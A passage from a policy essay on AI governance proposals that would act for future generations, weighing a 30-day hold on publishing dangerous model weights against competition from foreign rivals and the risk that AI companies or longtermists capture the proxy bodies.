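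People who act for the future can also be badly wrong. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a critique of John and MacAskill, cites the 20th-century fear of overpopulation. Experts predicted that resources would run out, and their predictions inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China. People with only a vague faith that humanity would feed itself turned out to be right. This is a strong reason not to let a proxy impose sacrifices based on a forecast. It is a much weaker reason not to let one impose a month's delay, which ends even if the forecast was wrong.

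### Rivals who do not wait

A hold in California or Brussels does not bind a company in another country. If there is an even chance that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model during the 30 days, the hold is half as likely to prevent the harm, and the loss needed to justify it doubles from $300 billion to $600 billion. If a similar model is already public, the hold achieves almost nothing.

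The law could therefore limit holds to models that are clearly more capable, in some dangerous respect, than any model whose weights are already public. Few models would qualify, and a month's delay is most likely to make a difference for those few. A company could still publish the weights from another country, so the rule should cover any developer that sells its services in the country, wherever it uploads them.

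An international agreement would work better. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could set a common notice period before anyone publishes the weights of models above an agreed capability level. Governments that distrust each other may accept notice more readily than a ban, because it places little burden on them and lets them know what their rivals are about to do.

Competition is a weaker objection to the other four designs because they need not slow a company much. An advocate can argue with a regulator while the company keeps working, and lawsuits over broken promises cost nothing to a company that keeps them. Outside directors might vote for a delay, but they would know what competitors were doing and could take that into account.

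### Capture by the companies

AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, pay them far more than a regulator could, and control most of the evidence. *Institutions for Future Generations* proposes judging designs partly by how easily other interests could co-opt them, and all five of these designs would be vulnerable. The advocate may hope for a job at one of the companies, and the panel may hear only what the companies' staff choose to explain. Certifiers like those Ball proposes might compete for customers by being lenient unless the government supervised them closely.

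Funding is the easiest part to fix. A government could charge the largest developers a levy and pass it to the proxy under a budget set for several years, so that neither a company nor a minister could cut the funds after an unwelcome report. A ban on moving straight from the proxy to an AI company would also help, though it would deter some good candidates. If Stix is right that institutions are hard to change later, these rules should be in the founding law.

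Dividing the powers among several bodies would offer further protection. A company that had won over the advocate would still have to deal with a court, and friendly directors could not stop a guardian from suing. This arrangement would cost more, and the bodies would have more room to contradict one another.

Longtermists, like companies, could capture a proxy. They have produced much of the writing on these designs, and the Forethought Foundation, which supports longtermist research, funded the list of 33 designs. Ekeli's objection to making environmentalists the voice of the future applies to longtermists too, even though they have thought about the subject longer than most people. John and MacAskill suggest that professional associations, rather than politicians, might select the researchers for their institutes. In AI, that could give the choice to people who work for the companies or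 share a single outlook. Israel's selection panel is a better model because a candidate needed votes from both politicians and academics.
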